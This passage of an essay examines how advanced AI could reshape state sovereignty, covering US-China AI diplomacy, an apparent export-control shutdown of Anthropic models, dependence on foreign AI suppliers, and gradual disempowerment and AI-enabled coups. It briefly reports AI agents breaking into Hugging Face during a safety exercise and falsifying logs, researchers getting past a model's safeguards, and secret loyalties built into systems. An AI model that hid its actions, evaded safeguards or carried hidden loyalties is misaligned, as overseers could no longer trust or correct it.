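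A penalty only for breaking a promise is better, but in this example it would have to exceed 100. A government that breaks a public promise does lose reputation, but that penalty is probably too small, since American voters might not punish a president for successfully deceiving an adversary, and a dominant state would have less need of foreign goodwill. A later president might also have different goals.

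Patell and Guest suggest several measures that the United States could begin soon:

- *Diplomacy.* Regular talks would give rivals some evidence of American aims and show Washington whether they felt reassured. Talk is cheap, however, and reveals little about how a state would behave once it was dominant.
- *Officials and laws.* A president could appoint people with a record of restraint, and Congress could demand a say before any first strike. The wording would matter. One bill from 2014 covered only combat involving members of the armed forces and lasting over a week, and an AI-enabled strike might involve no soldiers and finish in a day.
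- *AI that respects sovereignty.* Developers could write rules like those Delaney suggests into the documents that define how a model should behave. But users often get models to break their rules, and anyone with a copy of the model can cheaply remove its training to refuse. Rivals would also need to know that no secret model existed and that the known model's ordinary research would not yield weapons.
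- *Limits in hardware.* Chips like those that Aarne and Petrie propose could block dangerous capabilities, but they might take several years to develop.

Three more speculative measures would be harder to undo. In an *escrow*, the United States would place something valuable beyond its control. For example, it could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, and the host would seize or destroy them if the United States attacked a rival. A sum of money that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country with superintelligence, so Patell and Guest mention historical artefacts as a possible deposit, since AI could not make more of them. The United States might retake its property, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at the same time.

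*Active shields* are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up most of the arsenal, and their owner could try to trigger them by faking an attack. A weapon that switches itself off over foreign territory would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location.

*Automatic degradation* would disable American assets, such as the power supply of military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike. The nearest precedent is the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, but Russia and China denied that it was valid. Automatic degradation would take effect even if states disputed it, but a false alarm could cripple an innocent country's defences.

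No government is likely to accept these last three soon. But Patell and Guest point out that the United States may not need to offer a perfect guarantee. Rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the Americans will get one, and whether they would abuse it. In the earlier bargaining example, replacing a certain fall in power with a one-in-ten risk of it roughly halved the highest cost at which war was worthwhile. Modest reassurance could therefore prevent some wars, unless rivals are already convinced that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and abuse it.

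### Would rivals trust an AI referee?

AI might also help to monitor an agreement by comparing satellite images, electricity use and chip shipments far faster than human analysts could. It might even offer a way out of the dead zone. An AI inspector could in principle read a rival's code, answer one agreed question and then be erased, whereas a human inspector would remember the code. But the inspected state would fear that the inspector had a hidden channel for leaking secrets, and the other state would fear that its rival had shown the inspector false data.

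An AI mediator could hear each side's real minimum terms in confidence and announce only whether a deal was possible. But each side gains by exaggerating what it needs, even if the mediator is honest. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that, under fairly general conditions, no mediator can secure every deal that would benefit both a buyer and a seller whose valuations are secret, unless an outsider subsidises them. A mediator also cannot make the parties keep their promises.

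The most ambitious use of AI here is as a commitment device. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed that programs able to read each other's code can cooperate even when they play the prisoner's dilemma only once. Each program cooperates if the other's code matches its own, and cheats otherwise. This would help in the one case where repeated interaction can't sustain cooperation, when a single betrayal brings permanent victory. But a government would have to give up the power to switch off or replace its program, and its rival would have to be sure that it had.

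Rivals would also need to know that the system would do what it was programmed or trained to do. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, cast doubt on this in its first report, published on 1 July 2026. Its co-chair Maria Ressa said that "no expert today can promise" that the most advanced systems will follow instructions, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). The panel also warned of growing evidence that AI agents already violate instructions, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. This risk matters more for a system with authority to punish than for a monitor whose findings people can check.

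Smaller states would have to trust an AI referee built by one of the main competitors. A UN scientific panel found that many countries cannot independently evaluate the most advanced models, and that American and Chinese companies make nearly all of them. The panel also warned that by the time evidence about AI is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The report went to all 193 UN members before a first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, and the panel plans a fuller one in 2027.

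### What the United States and China have agreed

The two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have so far agreed to talk and to warn each other. After President Trump met President Xi in Washington in late September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also announced a separate channel for communicating about serious AI incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would qualify or what information each side would share.

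On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit of 18 and 19 November. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that, as of 17 November, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

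None of this limits what either country may build. The incident channel could still help when an accident looks like cheating, a problem the simple repeated game leaves out. If each round carries a 5 percent chance that an accident will trigger permanent retaliation, cooperation will last 20 rounds on average, even if nobody cheats. Such accidents have begun to happen. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. If Chinese agents did the same to an American hospital, Washington would need a quick and believable explanation.

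The value of a warning depends on the quality of the information behind it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other about it. A government could also falsely describe a deliberate attack as an accident, so the channel would work best alongside independent evidence, such as logs that neither side could alter.

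Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that the relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, which makes both reluctant to accept limits. But a close race also helps an agreement in one way, because as long as neither government expects to win outright, each still has to consider how the other might retaliate.

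## Do foreign suppliers and AI companies weaken sovereignty?

The United States and China can bargain over AI because companies under their jurisdiction make nearly all the most advanced models. Most other governments have to get their AI from those companies, and some may come to depend on it for everyday administration. The supplier's home government could then gain leverage over them, and the supplier might become powerful enough to rival a state.

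### Running a government on a foreign model

Suppose a medium-sized country uses an American company's model, running in American data centres, to assess taxes, help hospital doctors and sort its army's intelligence reports. This would affect Krasner's four kinds of sovereignty very differently.

A country that uses an AI model hosted abroad keeps its international legal sovereignty, since other states still recognise it and it can still sign treaties. But it immediately loses some interdependence sovereignty, or control over what crosses its border. Every tax return and X-ray that officials submit to the model leaves the country, and local inspectors cannot examine the machines that run it.

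Domestic sovereignty may increase at first, because a weak tax office using a foreign AI service could catch evaders it had always missed. But the gain lasts only while the service remains available, and as the clerks who used to do the work retire, the government also loses its ability to return to the old methods.

Vattelian sovereignty, or freedom from outside authority, is harder to judge. A government that signs a supply contract gives up some autonomy voluntarily, which Krasner distinguishes from coercion, but the supplier's terms can still limit the government's policy. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reports that Anthropic tried to stop the Pentagon from using its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon could turn to other American companies, but a small foreign army might have no good alternative.

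If Washington cut off the service, the damage would depend on how long each task could wait. The treasury could borrow for a month while tax assessments stopped. Hospitals would work more slowly, and an army in combat might not be able to wait an hour. Domestic sovereignty would suffer first, because the country would keep its laws and its seat at the United Nations but its officials could not carry out many of those laws. If Washington then offered to restore the service in return for a change in trade policy, the country would lose Vattelian sovereignty too.

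### Watching and choking

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explain how a state can gain such a hold over others. Global networks tend to concentrate in a few hubs because newcomers gain most by joining the network that others already use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") and cut others off from it (the "chokepoint effect").

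Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury obtained SWIFT records to trace terrorists' money. In 2012 the European Union, under American pressure, made SWIFT disconnect many Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to collect payment for its oil. To use a hub this way, a state needs jurisdiction over it and suitable laws and agencies. A state that does this also risks driving users to other networks.

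In *States and Markets* (1988), the British political economist Susan Strange distinguished relational power, which lets one state make another do something it would not otherwise do, from structural power, a broader kind that lets a state shape the framework within which others make their choices. She traced structural power to control over security, production, credit and knowledge.

A country that leads in AI has structural power even if it never threatens anyone. Foreign programmers learn its tools, and foreign hospitals organise their records to suit its software. Its companies also influence what foreigners read about themselves. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 described the islets of Dokdo as disputed between Japan and South Korea. The South Korean government rejects that description, and the answer encouraged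 Koreans to build their own models.

Foreign chips, cloud services and models expose a buyer to being cut off or watched, but to different degrees. A ban on chip sales works slowly because the chips a country already owns keep running for years, and the seller learns little about how the buyer uses them. A cloud company can suspend an account immediately and may be able to read what the customer stores. Models used over the internet expose a buyer the most, because officials' questions reveal what worries their government. Anthropic required 30-day retention of customer data for its Fable 5 model so that it could investigate misuse. That is a good safety reason, but a government could also demand those records.

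### The Fable and Mythos case

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending important software. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to deny both models to every foreign national, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everybody that night. Its older models kept working.

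In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, Freifeld reported for Reuters. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

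The danger may have been slight. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that all eight models the company tested could write the same code. One of the eight was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, the order denied foreigners something they could already get from China. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

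The order rested on two legal provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains why lawyers found this surprising. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over remote access. The department had also never used a rule about particular countries to restrict all foreigners.

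Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that users see only a model's answers, not the numerical weights that make it work, so Anthropic had arguably not released any technology. The government's best reply is that rivals can train their own models on those answers, a method called distillation. But the regulations on releases to foreigners inside the United States already exempt compiled software, even though engineers can reverse-engineer it with enough effort. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, leaving little for a court to block.

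The order affected allies as much as rivals. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the European Union went to the White House to regain access, and that Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance". It also lists NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency among those cut off, though it says elsewhere that the agency was still negotiating for access to Mythos.

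Gabriel Attal, a French presidential candidate, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, but the shutdown did much less practical harm. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026) points out that Europeans could still use OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it considers comparable to Fable 5, and that European governments had not yet built American models deeply into their administration.

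On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that these included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In return, the company agreed to work with the government on future releases and to report malicious activity, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*. Anthropic also offered officials earlier access to its most capable new models and computing capacity to test them. Washington's use of a chokepoint thus left it better able to monitor new models and their misuse.

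The case shows that Washington can cut off a model worldwide within hours, but also that this power was crude in 2026. The head of the bureau that administers the controls told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary, as S&P Global (2026) reported. The order deprived Americans of the models too, and it threatened Anthropic's own research by shutting out its foreign staff. Washington does not appear to have asked foreign governments for anything, so the case is weak evidence about whether it could use models to coerce them. To do that, a government would need to separate friends from enemies quickly, and the list of approved organisations was a first step towards this.

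### How much independence can a country buy?

Many governments have responded to this kind of dependence by building data centres at home. To test how much control this brings, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, examined 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operate 18 percent of the projects, which account for 48 percent of the total investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, American companies account for 56 percent of the value and domestic operators for 19 percent. The American and Chinese governments can both legally demand data that their companies hold abroad, so a data centre in one country may be subject to another country's legal demands.

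The researchers used investment as a rough substitute for computing capacity, could not identify an operator for more than a third of the total value, and stopped collecting data in 2024. China is probably underrepresented. They also cite an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is inside the United States. If American companies operate 48 percent of the rest, the US government has legal authority over about three quarters of the total through territory or ownership (0.54 + 0.48 × 0.46 ≈ 0.76). That figure is probably too high because of the gaps on China, but only a very large error would make most countries look independent.

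Owning a data centre building is also not enough for sovereignty if the equipment inside comes from abroad. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports research showing that only the United States, China and a handful of European countries have data centres on their own soil run by domestic cloud companies. Most of the chips inside came from the American company Nvidia, and factories in Taiwan made the vast majority.

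Yew and colleagues describe how companies meet governments' demand for independence by selling them "sovereign" clouds, models and data centres, and so help to define what "sovereign" means. They compare this to the twentieth century, when foreign oil companies held exclusive rights to large areas of the Middle East until governments there nationalised the oil. Nationalising data centres may work less well, because they need new chips every few years, while an oilfield keeps its value after the foreign companies leave.

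National models mainly give countries cultural control. Singapore's SEA-LION performs better in Indonesian languages than leading companies' models, and a Korean model can describe Dokdo as Koreans do. Matching the best American systems is far more expensive. AI Frontiers notes that Meta planned to invest $125 billion in 2026, more than Germany's defence budget, and that its models still trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The EU's proposed second Chips Act seeks €120 billion of investment by 2035, according to DigiconAsia. That is roughly what Meta planned to invest in 2026 alone.

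Open-weight models are a much cheaper way to guard against a foreign supplier cutting off access. Once a government has downloaded a model, nobody abroad can take it back or read the questions officials ask it. The country still needs chips to run the model, and the developer may keep the next version private.

| What the country uses | Can the supplier's home state see its data? | Can it stop the service? |
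|---|---|---|
| Foreign model over the internet | Yes, through the company | Yes, within hours |
| Foreign model in a local data centre with a foreign operator | Probably, through the operator | Yes |
| Open-weight or national model on the country's own machines | Not through the supplier | No, but it can block new chips and updates |

An inferior replacement can still remove most of a foreign state's leverage if a government can switch to it quickly. Suppose a complete loss of service would do 100 units of damage a month, and relying on a weaker model would do 10. If a government without preparations needed six months to switch, a year-long cut-off would do 660 units of damage (6 × 100 + 6 × 10). A government that had the same model ready and could switch in two weeks would suffer only 165 (0.5 × 100 + 11.5 × 10), a quarter as much.

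Small countries may not be able to afford even this much hardware. *Programmable Sovereignty* therefore proposes that states outside the United States and China pool enough computing power to make their dependence reversible, without trying to produce everything themselves. Pooling would be cheaper, but the country hosting the machines would control a hub its partners relied on, so they would need a firm agreement on who could use the machines in a crisis.

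Governments can also make the dependence mutual. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply equipment and chips that American AI companies need. Computing capacity is so scarce that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay xAI, a competitor, $1.25 billion a month to rent some. A country that hosted part of that capacity would have something to withhold in return. I think this leverage would protect an ally better in the next few years than a national model that trails the leading ones. But allies without such leverage would depend on those that had it, since Denmark, for example, could not stop Dutch machines from leaving the Netherlands.

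### Do AI companies rival states?

Ian Bremmer, the founder of the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in *The Technopolar Moment* (2021) that the largest technology companies had become powers in their own right. They set the rules for a digital space where people work, trade and argue, and over which governments had only limited control. In a "technopolar" world, such companies shape global affairs alongside states or instead of them. If Bremmer is right, AI could bring about Gilpin's deepest kind of change, in which a new type of actor replaces the old one.

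AI companies have no territory. They own buildings on land that governments rule, and Amazon could not defend its data centres in the Gulf when Iran bombed them. Every server is also subject to some state's police, which weakens the answer Bremmer would give, that digital space is the territory that matters.

Companies can decide what armies are able to do, even though they don't command them. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend his Starlink satellite internet service to Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet. The following year, the Pentagon began buying Starlink service for Ukraine under contract, which made Ukraine's access less dependent on Musk's decisions.

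Microsoft took in about $282 billion in its 2025 financial year, more than most governments collect, though its customers can leave, unlike citizens who have to pay taxes. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, close to Switzerland's annual output, but this comparison can mislead because a valuation reflects expected profits over many years and output covers only one.

Governments increasingly receive company heads almost like foreign leaders. Denmark appointed an ambassador to the technology industry in 2017. On 23 September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the UN Security Council, the Associated Press reported. The Council's rules let it invite anyone it considers competent to supply information, and Altman and Amodei had no vote, so the briefing was not recognition in Krasner's sense. No government treats an AI company as a sovereign that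 can sign treaties.

Bremmer's thesis is strongest on rule-making. A company decides which requests its model will refuse, and that decision applies in every country where people use the model. After the Fable case, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Governments have not agreed on a scale themselves, so they may judge the companies by the one the companies wrote.

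The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, seems to support Bremmer too. President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed that the companies would adopt internal controls, hire an external auditor and set up a board committee. According to the Associated Press, Trump described this as the companies agreeing to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The government gave the companies considerable influence over the rules by negotiating for promises it could write into law. But the same administration had forced one of the signatories to withdraw its best models three months earlier, so the companies all knew what it could do if it was dissatisfied.

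The EU relies on binding rules. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and require a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers give the EU leverage over companies that want European customers. They were of little use in June, when Europeans feared losing access to a model, because the decision belonged to the US government and threatening to ban the model would not have helped Europeans keep it.

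### What states can still do

Critics of the technopolar thesis reply that companies have power only as long as states allow it, because states can still tax, license, restrict or nationalise them. The Fable case is good evidence for this, since Anthropic said publicly that it thought the order was mistaken but obeyed it the same evening. Bove also observes that open hostility with the administration could have endangered Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public. Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's models in February, and in March the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its models on government contracts.

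The French AI and Digital Council said that the American approach now closely resembles the Chinese one, in which the state asserts control. It cited an executive order of 2 June that asks companies to give the government 30 days of access to new models before release.

The English East India Company had far more of the attributes of a state than any AI company has today, but its home government still took control of it. The Company had territory, revenue and, by William Dalrymple's account in *The Anarchy* (2019), an army of about 200,000 men, twice the size of Britain's. Parliament put its political decisions under government supervision in 1784 and transferred its territories and troops to the Crown in 1858. In the meantime the Company ruled much of India, so its eventual loss of power did little to help the Indian states it had defeated.

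The government of an AI company's home country can usually control it, while other governments have much less power over it. Italy blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 and obtained changes to OpenAI's privacy practices. But in 2025 Canada abandoned a tax on digital services, which would have fallen heavily on American technology companies, after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The companies benefited from their own government's power over Canada. AI is therefore more likely to move authority from many states to the one or two that host the leading companies than to the companies themselves.

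Even a home government may find nationalisation difficult. In 1952 President Truman seized American steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so without Congress. A steel mill would have kept working under new managers, but an AI company depends on researchers who could resign. If they did, the government might be left with a model that rivals would soon overtake. This gives the companies some protection while people still do most of the research. If the companies' own models take over that work, a government that seized a company would lose much less when its staff resigned.

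## What if governments no longer need their citizens' work?

AI researchers have some power over a government that seizes their company, because they can resign. Most citizens have a weaker form of this power, because governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, and people can bargain over the terms. International relations theory tends to treat population simply as a resource. Mearsheimer, for example, counts population and wealth as "latent power", from which a state can build an army. If AI supplied the labour and military force, a government could be strong abroad without its people's cooperation.

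### Bargaining for taxes and soldiers

The American sociologist Charles Tilly (1985), in *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime*, compared European rulers to racketeers, who charge people for protection against dangers they partly create. Kings needed their subjects' money to defeat their rivals. They used officials and courts to collect it, and these grew into the modern state, although nobody had planned one. Subjects resisted, and Tilly argues that this forced rulers to protect them and accept limits on royal power.

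Soldiers could resist too. Between 1798 and 1805, almost every department in southern France listed at least 30 percent of its conscripts as missing. Governments that wanted large and willing armies often gave something in return. Britain extended the vote to nearly all men over 21 in 1918, after conscripting millions of them. The United States lowered its voting age to 18 in 1971, while men too young to vote were fighting in Vietnam.

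Tilly warned that Europe's past is a poor guide to other regions. Many newer states got their weapons and training from foreign powers, so their rulers had less need to bargain with their own people. A government that bought automated security forces from abroad would be in much the same position.

### Labour, force and population

Suppose strikers make demands that would use up 15 percent of a government's revenue. If people produce nearly everything, a general strike costs the government far more than that, so it has good reason to give way. If machines bring in 90 percent of the revenue, even a complete strike costs it only 10 percent, so it loses less by waiting than by giving way.

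Governments would also need fewer people to carry out repression, so fewer could refuse orders. In August 1991 hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. They failed within three days, partly because elite troops would not storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was leading the opposition. Maria Stephan and Erica Chenoweth, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), found that 53 percent of major nonviolent campaigns since 1900 had succeeded, compared with 26 percent of violent ones. They attribute this partly to large peaceful movements making soldiers and officials more likely to change sides. Such movements would lose that advantage if those soldiers and officials were replaced by machines that obeyed whoever controlled them.

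Small countries might gain from the same change. Suppose one country has 10 million workers and another has 500 million, a ratio of 1 to 50. If each adds 500 million machine workers as capable as people, the ratio becomes about 1 to 2. But the larger country can probably afford more machines, so the small countries most likely to gain are those with plenty of money, electricity and access to chips. The United Arab Emirates has the money and electricity but buys its advanced chips from American companies, so it would depend on those companies to make up for its shortage of people.

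### Three ways citizens could lose power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies even if nobody seized power and every AI system did what it was told. In their view, economies and governments serve people tolerably well mainly because they cannot run without people's work. Wages make up about 60 percent of American output, and a government that relies on taxes from workers needs them to be healthy and educated.

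Companies and ministries have good reasons to replace people with cheaper and faster machines. Elections might continue, but politicians would increasingly rely on AI to draft laws and even to explain existing ones. Competition between states would speed up the shift to machines. In Tilly's account of Europe, a king who needed more soldiers had more reason to make concessions to his subjects. Kulveit and colleagues expect military rivalry to have the opposite effect once machines perform better than people, because a government that insisted on human soldiers and officials could fall behind one that did not.

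*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) focuses on what powerful people would gain by looking after everyone else. Drago and Laine expect companies to stop hiring beginners and then lay off staff at increasingly senior levels, which they call "pyramid replacement". They argue that once the powerful no longer profit from other people's work, they have little reason to pay for schools or hospitals. Drago and Laine compare them to rulers who can neglect their citizens because their money comes from natural resources.

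Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes three ways people could deliberately use AI to seize power. A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him, and would then need no human supporters. The leaders of an AI project could build secret loyalties into military robots or other systems that the army later bought. A few insiders could have sole use of AI that was better than any human expert at strategy, weapons design or hacking. Forethought thinks any of these could happen in an established democracy.

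| Account | Does anyone plan it? | What AI has to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Most human work in the economy, government and culture |
| Intelligence curse | No, but powerful people follow their own interests | Most paid work |
| AI-enabled coup | Yes | The soldiers and officials whom the plotters would otherwise need |

A coup requires much less automation than the other two scenarios, so it could happen while most people still have jobs. Courts, auditors and colleagues could try to stop its plotters, who would be identifiable people. Gradual disempowerment has no plotters, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to prevent it.

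### Do oil states show what would happen?

States funded by oil are the closest existing test of what happens when governments don't need their citizens' work. They are often called rentier states because they live on rents from a resource and depend less on taxing their people.

*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Michael Ross scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and tested whether fuel exports as a share of output helped predict the score five years later. He accounted for the state's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. A rise of one standard deviation in the fuel export share lowered the score by 0.49 points. For a state as dependent on oil as Kuwait or Nigeria, the total effect was a reduction of 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm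 products, which employ more people and bring governments less money, had no such effect.

When Ross took taxes into account, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17 percent. Taking military spending into account reduced it by 6 percent. Low taxes and well-funded armies therefore seem to explain only part of the pattern, which weakens any argument about AI that rests entirely on taxation.

The result also depended on comparing different countries. When Ross used fixed effects, which in essence compare each country only with itself over time, oil was no longer statistically significant. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo used this kind of comparison to challenge the result in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They suspected that something else in the histories of oil-dependent countries explained both their dependence and their lack of democracy, so they assembled data going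 back to 1800. They found that, among 53 states that relied on natural resources, more resource income went with less democracy in eight and with more democracy in 19, while the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) reanalysed the same data and found that both sides were partly right. Oil did not hold back democracy before the 1970s, when foreign companies kept most of the profits. Governments then nationalised the industry, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50 percent in the early 1960s to 98 percent by 1974. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Andersen and Ross argue that Haber and Menaldo missed this because many oil states did become somewhat more democratic, though much less than other countries did.

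The reanalysis is convincing about timing, but the size of the effect is uncertain. A large rise in oil income lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about 1 point out of 100 if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984.

The most useful finding for AI is that oil mattered once governments received the money. AI profits go first to private companies, most of them American or Chinese, so many governments would lose tax revenue from workers without gaining a new source of income. They would be poorer but not independent of their citizens in the way Kuwait's rulers are.

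The evidence is also more reassuring for rich democracies than for poor dictatorships. In Ross's model, a new oilfield exporting $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country of 20 million people by 0.93 points if income per person is $800, but by only 0.16 points if it is $8,000. Large discoveries did no visible harm to democracy in Norway or Britain. Andersen and Ross report that oil helps dictatorships survive but, on average, does not affect existing democracies.

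Oil gives a ruler money, but he still has to hire workers and soldiers. In late 1978 Iranian oil workers went on strike against the Shah and cut off most of his exports. The following February his army declared itself neutral, and his government fell. A ruler with automated oilfields and automated soldiers would have been much harder to remove, so AI may reduce rulers' dependence on their citizens more than oil has.

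### Would these governments fight more wars?

Established democracies have very rarely fought one another, a pattern known as the democratic peace. One explanation comes from Immanuel Kant, who argued in 1795, when few democracies existed, that citizens whose consent is needed for war will hesitate because they have to do the fighting and pay for it. If machines did the fighting and produced the wealth that funded it, that reason to hesitate would largely disappear. Other scholars credit the democratic peace to shared habits of compromise, or to open debate that makes a democracy's intentions easier to read. These could survive if elections still decided who governed.

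Coups would damage the democratic peace more directly, because it applies only between two democracies. If half of all states are democracies, it covers about a quarter of all pairs of states, but if that share falls to a quarter, it covers only about one pair in sixteen.

Leaders also consider what will happen to them if they lose a war. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argued in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* (1999) that elected leaders choose their wars carefully because they cannot buy off millions of disappointed voters after a defeat. A dictator who depends on a few generals can keep them loyal with money and privileges, and if AI replaced the generals, he would have even fewer people to satisfy. Jessica Weeks found in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) that civilian dictators whose colleagues can remove them start conflicts about as rarely as democracies do, while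 dictators without this check start more. Her finding suggests that an AI-enabled coup would produce a government especially likely to start conflicts, because few people would be able to remove its leader.

But fear of punishment can also prolong wars. Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans argued in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010) that leaders who expect to lose office, and perhaps their lives, after a bad outcome are less willing to make concessions. A dictator whose machines made him safe at home could accept a humiliating peace. He might start more wars than a less secure dictator but find them easier to end.

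Casualties are the most visible restraint on democracies at war. The political scientist John Mueller found in *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973) that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell by about 15 percentage points each time casualties rose tenfold. If the same held in a war where robots cut casualties from 50,000 to 500, support would be about 30 points higher. This is a rough guess, since both wars relied on conscripts. Michael Horowitz and Matthew Levendusky later found in survey experiments that the prospect of a draft makes Americans less willing to support a war.

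Robots would protect only the soldiers they replaced. A government that sent them against an opponent too weak to strike back might suffer almost no casualties, but its cities would be as exposed as before in a war with a nuclear power. If casualties no longer restrained governments, the change would therefore matter most for small wars and interventions, of which Monteiro counted many after the Cold War.

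### Could citizens keep their leverage?

Pensioners are the best evidence that people can keep political power without working. Few of them have jobs and almost none could fight, but governments in rich democracies rarely cut their pensions because they vote in large numbers. If votes are enough to keep that power, a whole population could live on the output of machines, much as pensioners now live on the work of others.

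Votes matter only if leaders who lose elections leave office. If a defeated president refuses to go, officials and soldiers have to stop obeying him. Pensioners no longer work, but they can rely on other people to do this. In a country with an automated administration and army, there might be no such people.

Owning shares in AI companies or receiving payments from a public fund might also protect citizens. Kulveit and colleagues object that redistribution makes people depend on the state just as the state stops depending on them. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Shares that people own directly would be somewhat safer, because a government would have to confiscate them openly, but the owners would still need courts whose orders the government obeyed.

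People would also still be consumers, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the American economy. Their spending gives them less power than that share suggests, because most of them earn the money by working. If the government gave them the money instead, companies would still compete for their business, but the government could decide how much they had to spend.

The change may also be slow. Most executives in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite had not yet seen AI affect employment or productivity at their firms. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled with a third of jobs still needing people, workers could still strike. But a slow change might not alarm anyone in time. In a simple model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation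 and collapse before it is complete, so workers would feel prosperous while they still had the power to demand guarantees.

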